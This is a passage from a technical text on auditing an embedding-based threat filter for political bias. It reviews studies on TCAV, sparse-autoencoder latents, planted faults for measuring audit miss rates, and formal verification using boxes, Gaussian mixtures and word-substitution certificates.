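TCAV could detect reliance on the tag and the stripes if the user tested for those concepts, but it struggled with the blur even when the user tested for it. When the user tested only other concepts, such as clinical ones, the results for faulty and normal classifiers weren't significantly different. An auditor would face the same problem if they tested every latent on the political list but the filter was responding to something that wasn't on it. The audit would give the same result whether or not the filter was faulty, so a clean result would be no evidence that the filter was working properly.

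Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Among people who didn't know about possible planted signals, the median rating of a faulty classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three methods tested, so the explanations made them somewhat more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject it. Only people who knew what to look for and also had TCAV rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2.

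The study covered only images and didn't test SAEs. Nejadgholi and colleagues later had some success with TCAV on text, but they knew which concept they were looking for. The experiments on spurious correlation removal are more encouraging, because in one version the researchers found latents behind a planted gender bias without using a probe for gender.

### Checking the latents themselves

An audit can also miss a fault because a latent doesn't detect what its name suggests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines latents that seem to respond to reasoning. Researchers often find such latents by comparing activations on texts with and without step-by-step reasoning. But reasoning texts contain words like "wait" and "therefore" unusually often, so the latents might be responding to those words.

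For each model and dataset, Ma, Liang and colleagues took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. They inserted a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activate each latent into ordinary text. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

They used a language model to test 248 of the remaining latents. The model proposed what each latent detected, then tried to show that the latent didn't detect reasoning. In up to ten rounds per latent, it wrote texts that contained no reasoning but strongly activated the latent, and it paraphrased reasoning texts so that the latent barely activated. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine detector of reasoning.

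This test is hard, and detectors of many other broad concepts might fail it too. The result also concerns only single latents, and Ma, Liang and colleagues note that information about reasoning could be spread across many.

They suggest why sparse training might favor such cues. Suppose the political content of a message consists of one fixed cue, with strength 1, and 100 other directions that vary with the wording, each with strength 0.1. Together, the 100 directions contribute as much to the squared length as the cue does, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. If these directions are all at right angles and each has its own latent, the sparsity penalty lowers every activation by λ/2 and sets those below λ/2 to zero. With λ = 0.4, the cue keeps an activation of 0.8 and the other 100 are set to zero. The "politics" latent would then mostly detect the cue, perhaps words like "vote" and "senator", and the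 rest of the political content would end up in the residual.

An auditor can apply the same test to the latents on the political list. Adding "vote" and "senator" to messages about a talent show or a Roman history class would show whether a latent responds only to the words. Paraphrasing harmless political messages without those words is more important for a claim of blindness. If the political latents then turn off, they don't cover enough political content to support the argument from the dictionary, and the auditor should run the paraphrases through the filter.

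A latent can also appear to represent a concept but never activate on it. Bal studied this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026), using a small artificial model whose true features he knew. Researchers often count a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some latent's decoder direction is at least 0.90. Bal also checked whether the latent was ever active when the feature was present.

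In an SAE deliberately made worse by keeping too many latents active, the matching latent never activated for 17 of 22 features. The paper's abstract describes this as up to 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 bar, which can't be right because only about 11% of the features passed it in that SAE. In a more carefully controlled rerun, 18 of the 22 features passed, and the matching latent never activated for 3 of those. In a good SAE, all 22 passed, and the matching latent never activated for 2.

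The five cases in the rerun had the same cause. The model represented two features in opposite directions, and the SAE had one latent for both. The latent was active for only one of the features, but the comparison ignored the sign of the cosine, so the latent seemed to match both almost perfectly. Counting only positive cosines would have excluded the false matches.

Something similar could happen in the earlier two-party example if the dictionary had a single latent that was active only for the government's supporters. Ablating it on an opposition message would change nothing. With a linear head, the auditor could still find the effect by reading w·d, as with absorption. Before treating a zero from ablation as evidence, the auditor should at least check how often the latent was active on the test messages, which takes a single pass through the encoder.

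Bal also tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, an older language model, with 83 concepts. Even with a lower bar of 0.5, only 7 concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never activated on its concept. A single latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. These numbers are small, and nearly all the detailed evidence comes from the artificial model, but the resulting advice is easy to adopt. Bal recommends against basing automatic decisions on whether a latent activates, and suggests repeating the checks whenever someone retrains the SAE.

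### Planting dependences in the filter

The auditor can measure how well a complete audit works by planting faults in copies of the threat filter, as Adebayo and colleagues did with image classifiers. One team could take the original training data, label some harmless messages about a chosen topic as threats, and train a new head. A second team that doesn't know the topic would then carry out the audit. The first team should also prepare some filters without a planted fault, because otherwise an audit that finds a fault in every filter would get a perfect score.

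Suppose the second team catches all 20 of 20 planted dependences. By the same formula as before, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

To bring the upper limit on its miss rate below 5%, the filter would have to catch 59 out of 59 examples, and to bring it below 1%, 299 out of 299. Training a linear head on existing embeddings takes little compute, but each filter also needs a new audit, including any human reading that requires.

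The limit applies only to dependences like the planted ones. Faults that affect more than 85% of relevant inputs, as in the image study, are easier to find than a filter's tendency to flag one harmless political message in a thousand. In that study, a classifier that switched its answer on 9% of images with the tag would still have counted as normal. The first team should therefore include weak dependences and narrow topics, such as parish councils. It also shouldn't plant the fault along the direction of one of the dictionary's latents, because an audit with that dictionary would find it too easily.

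How much a successful audit should reassure us also depends on how likely a fault was in the first place. Suppose that before the audit we think there is a 20% chance that the filter depends on politics. If the audit misses 14% of such dependences and passes 95% of sound filters, the chance that a filter that passes is faulty is

0.20 × 0.14 / (0.20 × 0.14 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 4%

If real dependences are subtler than the planted ones and the audit misses 60% of them, passing the audit only lowers the chance that the classifier depends on the category from 20% to about 14%.

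## Proving the claim for a region of embedding space

A sample can't show that the threat filter never flags harmless political speech, but a proof can cover every embedding in a region. The auditor calculates the highest score the head gives anywhere in the region and checks that it is below the threshold. This is easy for a linear head. Showing that the region contains the embeddings of harmless political messages is much harder.

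### The highest score in a box

The simplest region is a box, which limits each coordinate of the embedding separately, so that lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ. A linear head adds up one term per coordinate, and the auditor can maximize each term on its own. If wᵢ is positive, the term wᵢxᵢ is largest at the upper limit, and if wᵢ is negative, it is largest at the lower limit. The highest score in the box is therefore

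s_max = Σᵢ max(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

The earlier head has w = (2, −1), b = −1 and a threshold of 2.2. If the first coordinate runs from 0.1 to 1.2 and the second from −0.3 to 0.8 in a sample of harmless political messages, those ranges define a box containing the whole sample. The highest score in the box is 2.4 + 0.3 − 1 = 1.7, at the corner (1.2, −0.3). This is below the threshold, so the filter flags nothing in the box.

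Now suppose the auditor adds a message with embedding (1.5, 0.6). It scores 1.4 and passes, but the box has to stretch to include it. The worst corner moves to (1.5, −0.3), which scores 2.3, so the proof fails even though no message in the sample is at that corner.

This problem grows with the number of coordinates. Suppose there are 1,024 coordinates and each weight in w is 0.0625 or −0.0625, so w has length 2. If the box extends 0.1 either way from its center in every coordinate, its worst corner scores 6.4 more than its center. But if the coordinates of real messages vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.03, their scores have a standard deviation of only 0.06. The corner is also 3.2 away from the center. If all embeddings have length 1 and the center has length at most 1, no message can be there, because every message is within 2 of the center.

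Other shapes can give a tighter bound. A ball of radius 1 around the same center would contain most of these messages, and no point in it scores more than ‖w‖ × 1 = 2 above the center.

### Boxes around harmful prompts

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) uses boxes to examine classifiers that detect harmful prompts. It tries to prove that the classifier flags every point in a harmful region, which is the opposite of silence. This requires the lowest score in the box instead of the highest, so each max in the formula becomes a min.

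They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They took 10,000 harmful exchanges from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech, and drew boxes around the vectors that each classifier's head takes as input. To make the boxes tighter, they first rotated the axes to line up with the directions in which the vectors vary most. The rotation adds no error, because rotating w in the same way leaves every score unchanged.

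Kezins and colleagues tried a single box for each classifier and several smaller boxes around clusters of prompts. Every configuration contained points that the classifier failed to flag. They describe these points as safety holes but can't show what text would exploit them, because they know of no way to turn such a point back into a prompt.

The classifiers do miss some real prompts. Among the 10,000 harmful exchanges, the lowest scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were 0.070 for BERT (threshold 0.48), 0.002 for GPT-2 (threshold 0.37) and 0.003 for Llama (threshold 0.80). A single box around all the exchanges has to include these, so the proof for that box was bound to fail. Running the classifiers on the same exchanges would have revealed the misses without any boxes, and in readable text.

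Even a successful proof might have covered only a small share of new exchanges. Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 of the exchanges and checked how many of the other 100 fell inside. For Llama, only 23% fell inside the single box, and at most 28% did with several boxes. Yet the Llama classifier was the best of the three at telling harmful from harmless prompts.

They also tried replacing the boxes with Gaussian mixtures, which describe the harmful vectors as a blend of bell-shaped clouds. If x has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then

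s ~ N(w·μ + b, wᵀΣw)

and the probability that s exceeds the threshold follows from the normal distribution. For a mixture, the auditor averages these probabilities, weighted by the size of each cloud. By this measure, GPT-2 flagged 90% of the modelled harmful distribution, Llama 80% and BERT 55%.

BERT reached 100% at a lower threshold of 0.13, but that figure must be rounded, because a Gaussian extends infinitely and some of it always lies on the wrong side of the threshold. At least one of the harmful exchanges also scored 0.070. This method could therefore support a claim that the threat filter rarely flags harmless political messages, but not that it never does.

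The result also depends on how well the mixture fits. At the higher threshold, BERT flagged 86 of 100 harmful ToxiGen prompts in a direct test, far more than the 55% calculated from the mixture. If those 100 prompts were typical, the single Gaussian that Kezins and colleagues fitted for BERT must describe its vectors badly.

### A bound that uses the dictionary

A box limits coordinates that have no meaning on their own. With a concept dictionary, the auditor can put limits on the latents instead. The derivation below is original to this text and has had no outside review, but each step is elementary. It starts from the earlier breakdown of a linear head's score:

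s = Σᵢ aᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·r + w·b_dec + b

Consider all embeddings that meet three conditions:

- At most k latents are active.
- The activation of latent i is between 0 and uᵢ.
- The residual r has a length of at most R.

Latent i can add at most uᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the score if w·dᵢ is positive, and at most zero otherwise. Since no more than k latents are active, all of them together add at most T, the sum of the k largest positive values of uᵢ(w·dᵢ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the residual's share to ‖w‖R. So

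s ≤ T + ‖w‖R + w·b_dec + b

For example, suppose k = 3, the three largest possible contributions are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, ‖w‖ = 2, R = 0.1 and w·b_dec + b = −1. The score is then at most 0.35 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.45, so with a threshold of 0, the filter flags nothing in the region. The proof works for any R up to 0.325. If residuals can be as long as 0.4, the upper bound on the score rises to 0.35 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.15 and the proof fails, although the filter may still flag nothing.

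Unlike the argument from the dictionary, this bound doesn't depend on how the latents are named. The sum includes every latent, so a "protest" latent that has absorbed the political direction counts at its full weight. The bound therefore remains valid under splitting, merging and absorption, though these can make it looser.

The latents' names matter again when the auditor chooses the region. A working filter flags some messages, so no bound below the threshold can hold for every message. The auditor might set uᵢ = 0 for every latent named after violence or weapons, and prove that the filter flags no message on which those latents are off and the other limits hold. This would cover most campaign leaflets. But "We will bury them at the polls" might activate a latent for violence, and then the proof would not apply to one of the messages the filter is most likely to get wrong.

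The limit R must hold for every embedding in the region, so an average reconstruction error isn't enough. The operator can measure the residual of each message as it arrives, but the guarantee doesn't cover any message whose residual is longer than R.

The bound may also be too loose to use. With 32 active latents that can each add 0.1, T is 3.2. That total is reached only if all 32 hit their maximum in the same message, which is unlikely if they represent subjects as different as elections, football and recipes. The auditor could tighten the other main term by limiting w·r directly, since w·r is usually much smaller than ‖w‖R. But the more the region's definition depends on w, the closer the certificate comes to the empty statement that the filter doesn't flag messages with low scores.

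A similar bound applies to invariance. Suppose two messages activate all the non-political latents equally, and only one of them activates any political latents. Their scores differ by at most

T_pol + 2‖w‖R

where T_pol is the sum of the k largest values of uᵢ|w·dᵢ| among the political latents. The factor of 2 is there because both messages have a residual. If the three contributions in the example are all from political latents, the difference is at most 0.35 + 0.4 = 0.75. The auditor no longer has to assume that the residual is free of politics, but still has to assume it of the other latents.

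### The gap between the region and the category

A region can differ from the category in two ways. It can contain points that no harmless political message produces, which may make a true claim impossible to prove. It can also leave out some harmless political messages, in which case a correct proof doesn't cover them. The second mismatch is more dangerous for an auditor because the proof still succeeds.

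Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this problem the embedding gap. Studies of this kind usually report "verifiability", the share of regions for which the proof succeeds. Casadio and colleagues propose also reporting "generalisability", the share of a target set of sentences whose embeddings fall inside the regions:

generalisability = number of target embeddings inside the regions / number of target embeddings

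The 23% for Llama's box is the same kind of measurement. Casadio and colleagues produce their target sentences from a dataset by introducing typing errors, deleting or reordering words, and having language models rephrase whole sentences.

Improving one measure tends to worsen the other. If an auditor draws a tiny cube around each known message, nearly every proof may succeed, but the cubes may contain no other messages. Larger cubes contain more messages, but it is harder to prove anything about them.

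Casadio and colleagues found a better compromise by drawing each box around a sentence and several altered versions of it. One of their datasets contains questions such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", which a chatbot may have a legal duty to answer truthfully, and the other contains medical questions. Their boxes did better on both measures than cubes of a fixed size, partly because they happened to be a good size and partly because their shape followed the meaning of the sentences. Training the classifier on the worst points in these boxes made more proofs succeed.

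A box can also contain a sentence with a different meaning, which Casadio and colleagues call an embedding error. They used a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and got "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which leaves out the question of whether the listener is human. If both sentences fall in the same box, proving that the classifier gives the whole box one label also proves that it mislabels one of them. For the threat filter, a box around variants of "We will bury them at the polls" might include "We will bury them behind the polling station". Proving that the filter is silent on that whole box would then prove that it misses a threat.

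The convex hull of a set of points, the smallest convex region containing them, would fit more tightly than a box. Casadio and colleagues rule it out because it takes too long to compute in many dimensions. With a linear head, though, the auditor doesn't have to compute it. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the embeddings of messages in the sample, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores. The highest score in the hull therefore belongs to one of the messages, and the filter flags nothing in the hull exactly when it flags none of the sample.

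This proof covers infinitely many points but gives the auditor no information beyond the test on the sample. It will also apply to hardly any new messages if the sample is small. For example, the hull of 1,000 embeddings in 1,024 dimensions has zero width in at least 25 directions, so a new embedding will almost certainly lie outside it.

Suppose an auditor does find a useful region, proves that the filter flags nothing in it, and finds that 980 of 1,000 new harmless political messages fall inside. The filter can then flag at most 20 of the 1,000. But the auditor could run the filter on the same messages and count the flags directly. That count can't exceed 20 and may well be zero, so the proof never gives a better estimate of the flag rate than the direct test.

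The proof adds a guarantee that, unlike a sampling limit, doesn't depend on which messages are common. It still holds for every message in the region when an election changes what people write about, or when someone searches for a harmless wording that the filter will flag.

### Describing the region in words

An auditor can also define a region with a description instead of a sample. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues did this for images in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024), using CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and captions in the same space. They measured the strength of a concept in a picture as the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the average embedding of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". This let them write specifications such as "if the classifier predicts *truck*, wheels are stronger than ears".

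The classifier they report on was not CLIP but ResNet18, an image classifier with its own embeddings and a linear head. To connect the two, they fitted a map from ResNet18's embedding z to CLIP's:

z_CLIP ≈ Mz + d

On test images, the map accounted for 78.6% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings, but it didn't always preserve what CLIP had recognized. For example, CLIP correctly classified one photograph of a plane. When Mangal and colleagues applied the map to ResNet18's embedding of the same photograph, the result was classified as "ship", the same mistake ResNet18 had made.

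The check of a specification started with a box around the embeddings of images that the classifier assigns to a class. A solver then searched the box for a point that the classifier would label a truck but that has a higher cosine with the concept vector for ears than with the one for wheels. Both conditions are linear, since the point's length cancels when its two cosines are compared, so the search took seconds at most.

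The specifications held only in small regions. Boxes around all the images of a class contained many violations, while smaller boxes around subgroups contained less severe violations. Two of the 11 small boxes for trucks satisfied every specification, but each contained only one point. Mangal and colleagues think many of the violations come from parts of the boxes that don't correspond to any real image, and they note that nobody knows how to describe the set of realistic inputs exactly.

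Their language can also express a claim close to silence, which for the threat filter would be "if politics is stronger than violence, the filter does not flag the message". Mangal and colleagues mention specifications of this form but don't report results for them. A proof would cover every embedding in the chosen box that is closer to "politics" than to "violence", whether or not anyone had collected such a message. Its value would depend on how well those two directions represent the concepts. A threat to shoot a senator could well be closer to "politics", and a filter that correctly flagged it would violate the specification. If the auditor takes the directions from a different embedding model, errors in the map between the models also affect the proof.

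Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, certify predictions under a gradual change in meaning. They choose two captions that differ in one attribute, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". They then rotate the part of the image's embedding that lies in the plane spanned by the two caption embeddings, and leave the rest unchanged. In one example, CLIP's prediction stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the rotation and then becomes "samosa".

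They can find the exact point of change because each comparison between two labels has a simple formula. The score of a linear head has the same form. If φ is the angle of rotation, then

s(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where A, B and C depend on the message, the two captions and the head. If the rotation passes through the peak of this curve, the highest score on the path is √(A² + B²) + C.

Suppose an auditor of the threat filter rotates a message from "a message about business" to "a message about politics" as φ runs from 0° to 90°, with A = 0.6, B = 0.8 and C = 1.3. The message scores 1.9 at the start and 2.1 at the end, both below the threshold of 2.2. But the score peaks at 2.3 near 53°, and the filter flags everything between about 27° and 79°. Testing only the two ends would miss this range. With C = 1.1, the peak is 2.1 and the filter flags nothing along the path.

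This guarantee covers a path in embedding space, and real changes of topic may not follow that path. Yang and colleagues allow for some deviation by extending the guarantee to all embeddings within a distance δ of the path. With a linear head, this requires the score along the path to stay more than δ‖w‖ below the threshold. In the example with a peak score of 2.1 and ‖w‖ = 2, δ has to be less than 0.05. They do not estimate how large δ is for real images and leave the user to choose it.

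To see how well the paths match reality, they compared them with paths fitted to sequences of real photographs, measuring the share of each path's length on which the prediction stays the same. When captions specified the change, the average difference between the two shares ranged from zero to 26.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset and attribute. The difference was largest for changes of viewpoint in aircraft photographs. Some of the zeros are weak evidence of a match, because there may have been no change of prediction to find.

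Each of these certificates also starts from one input. An auditor with 3,000 messages would get 3,000 certified curves, which would still leave nearly all of the embedding space uncovered.

### Starting from a list of words

The gap is smaller if the auditor first lists the texts the claim should cover and then builds a region that contains all of them. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, did this for changes to individual words. They trained small language models to predict from a written description whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and tried to prove that gendered words don't affect the prediction.

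Before training each predictor, they trained its word embeddings to place gendered words such as "man" and "woman" close together. For each sentence, they then calculated two distances:

- ε_max is the largest amount by which every coordinate of every word's embedding can change while the proof still shows that the prediction stays the same.
- δ is the largest change in any coordinate when a word is replaced by one of its listed alternatives.

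If δ ≤ ε_max, no combination of the listed replacements can change the prediction.

Chen and colleagues tested 50 sentences and obtained certificates for 90% with a model of eight transformer blocks (the repeated layers of a language model), but for only 12% with a model of ten blocks, although both models were 88% accurate. Because the method uses approximations, it can fail to certify a true claim, though it never certifies a false one. The ten-block model may therefore be less fair, or it may only be harder to analyse.

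They used the same approach to certify that a toxicity detector's output stays the same when a user swaps one toxic word for another, and succeeded for 50% of the sentences. These certificates depend heavily on the word list. Their examples of toxic terms include "gay", which many people use to describe themselves, so a stable output isn't always desirable.

An auditor of the threat filter could list politicians, parties and offices alongside non-political replacements such as dentists, clubs and shops. If each sentence has one replaceable word, the auditor does not need a proof over a region. With 3,000 sentences and 1,000 options, the auditor can run the filter on all 3 million versions, which proves or refutes the claim for exactly those texts. But a single sentence with six replaceable words and 50 options for each has more than 15 billion versions, so only a proof over a region is practical.

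That region would have to start at the words and pass through the entire embedding model to reach the head. Chen and colleagues left out even BERT because current methods can't handle a model of that size. For a filter built on a large embedding model, the auditor can therefore test every item on a finite list or prove a claim about the head alone, but can't yet prove a claim that covers every step from a message's words to the filter's decision.
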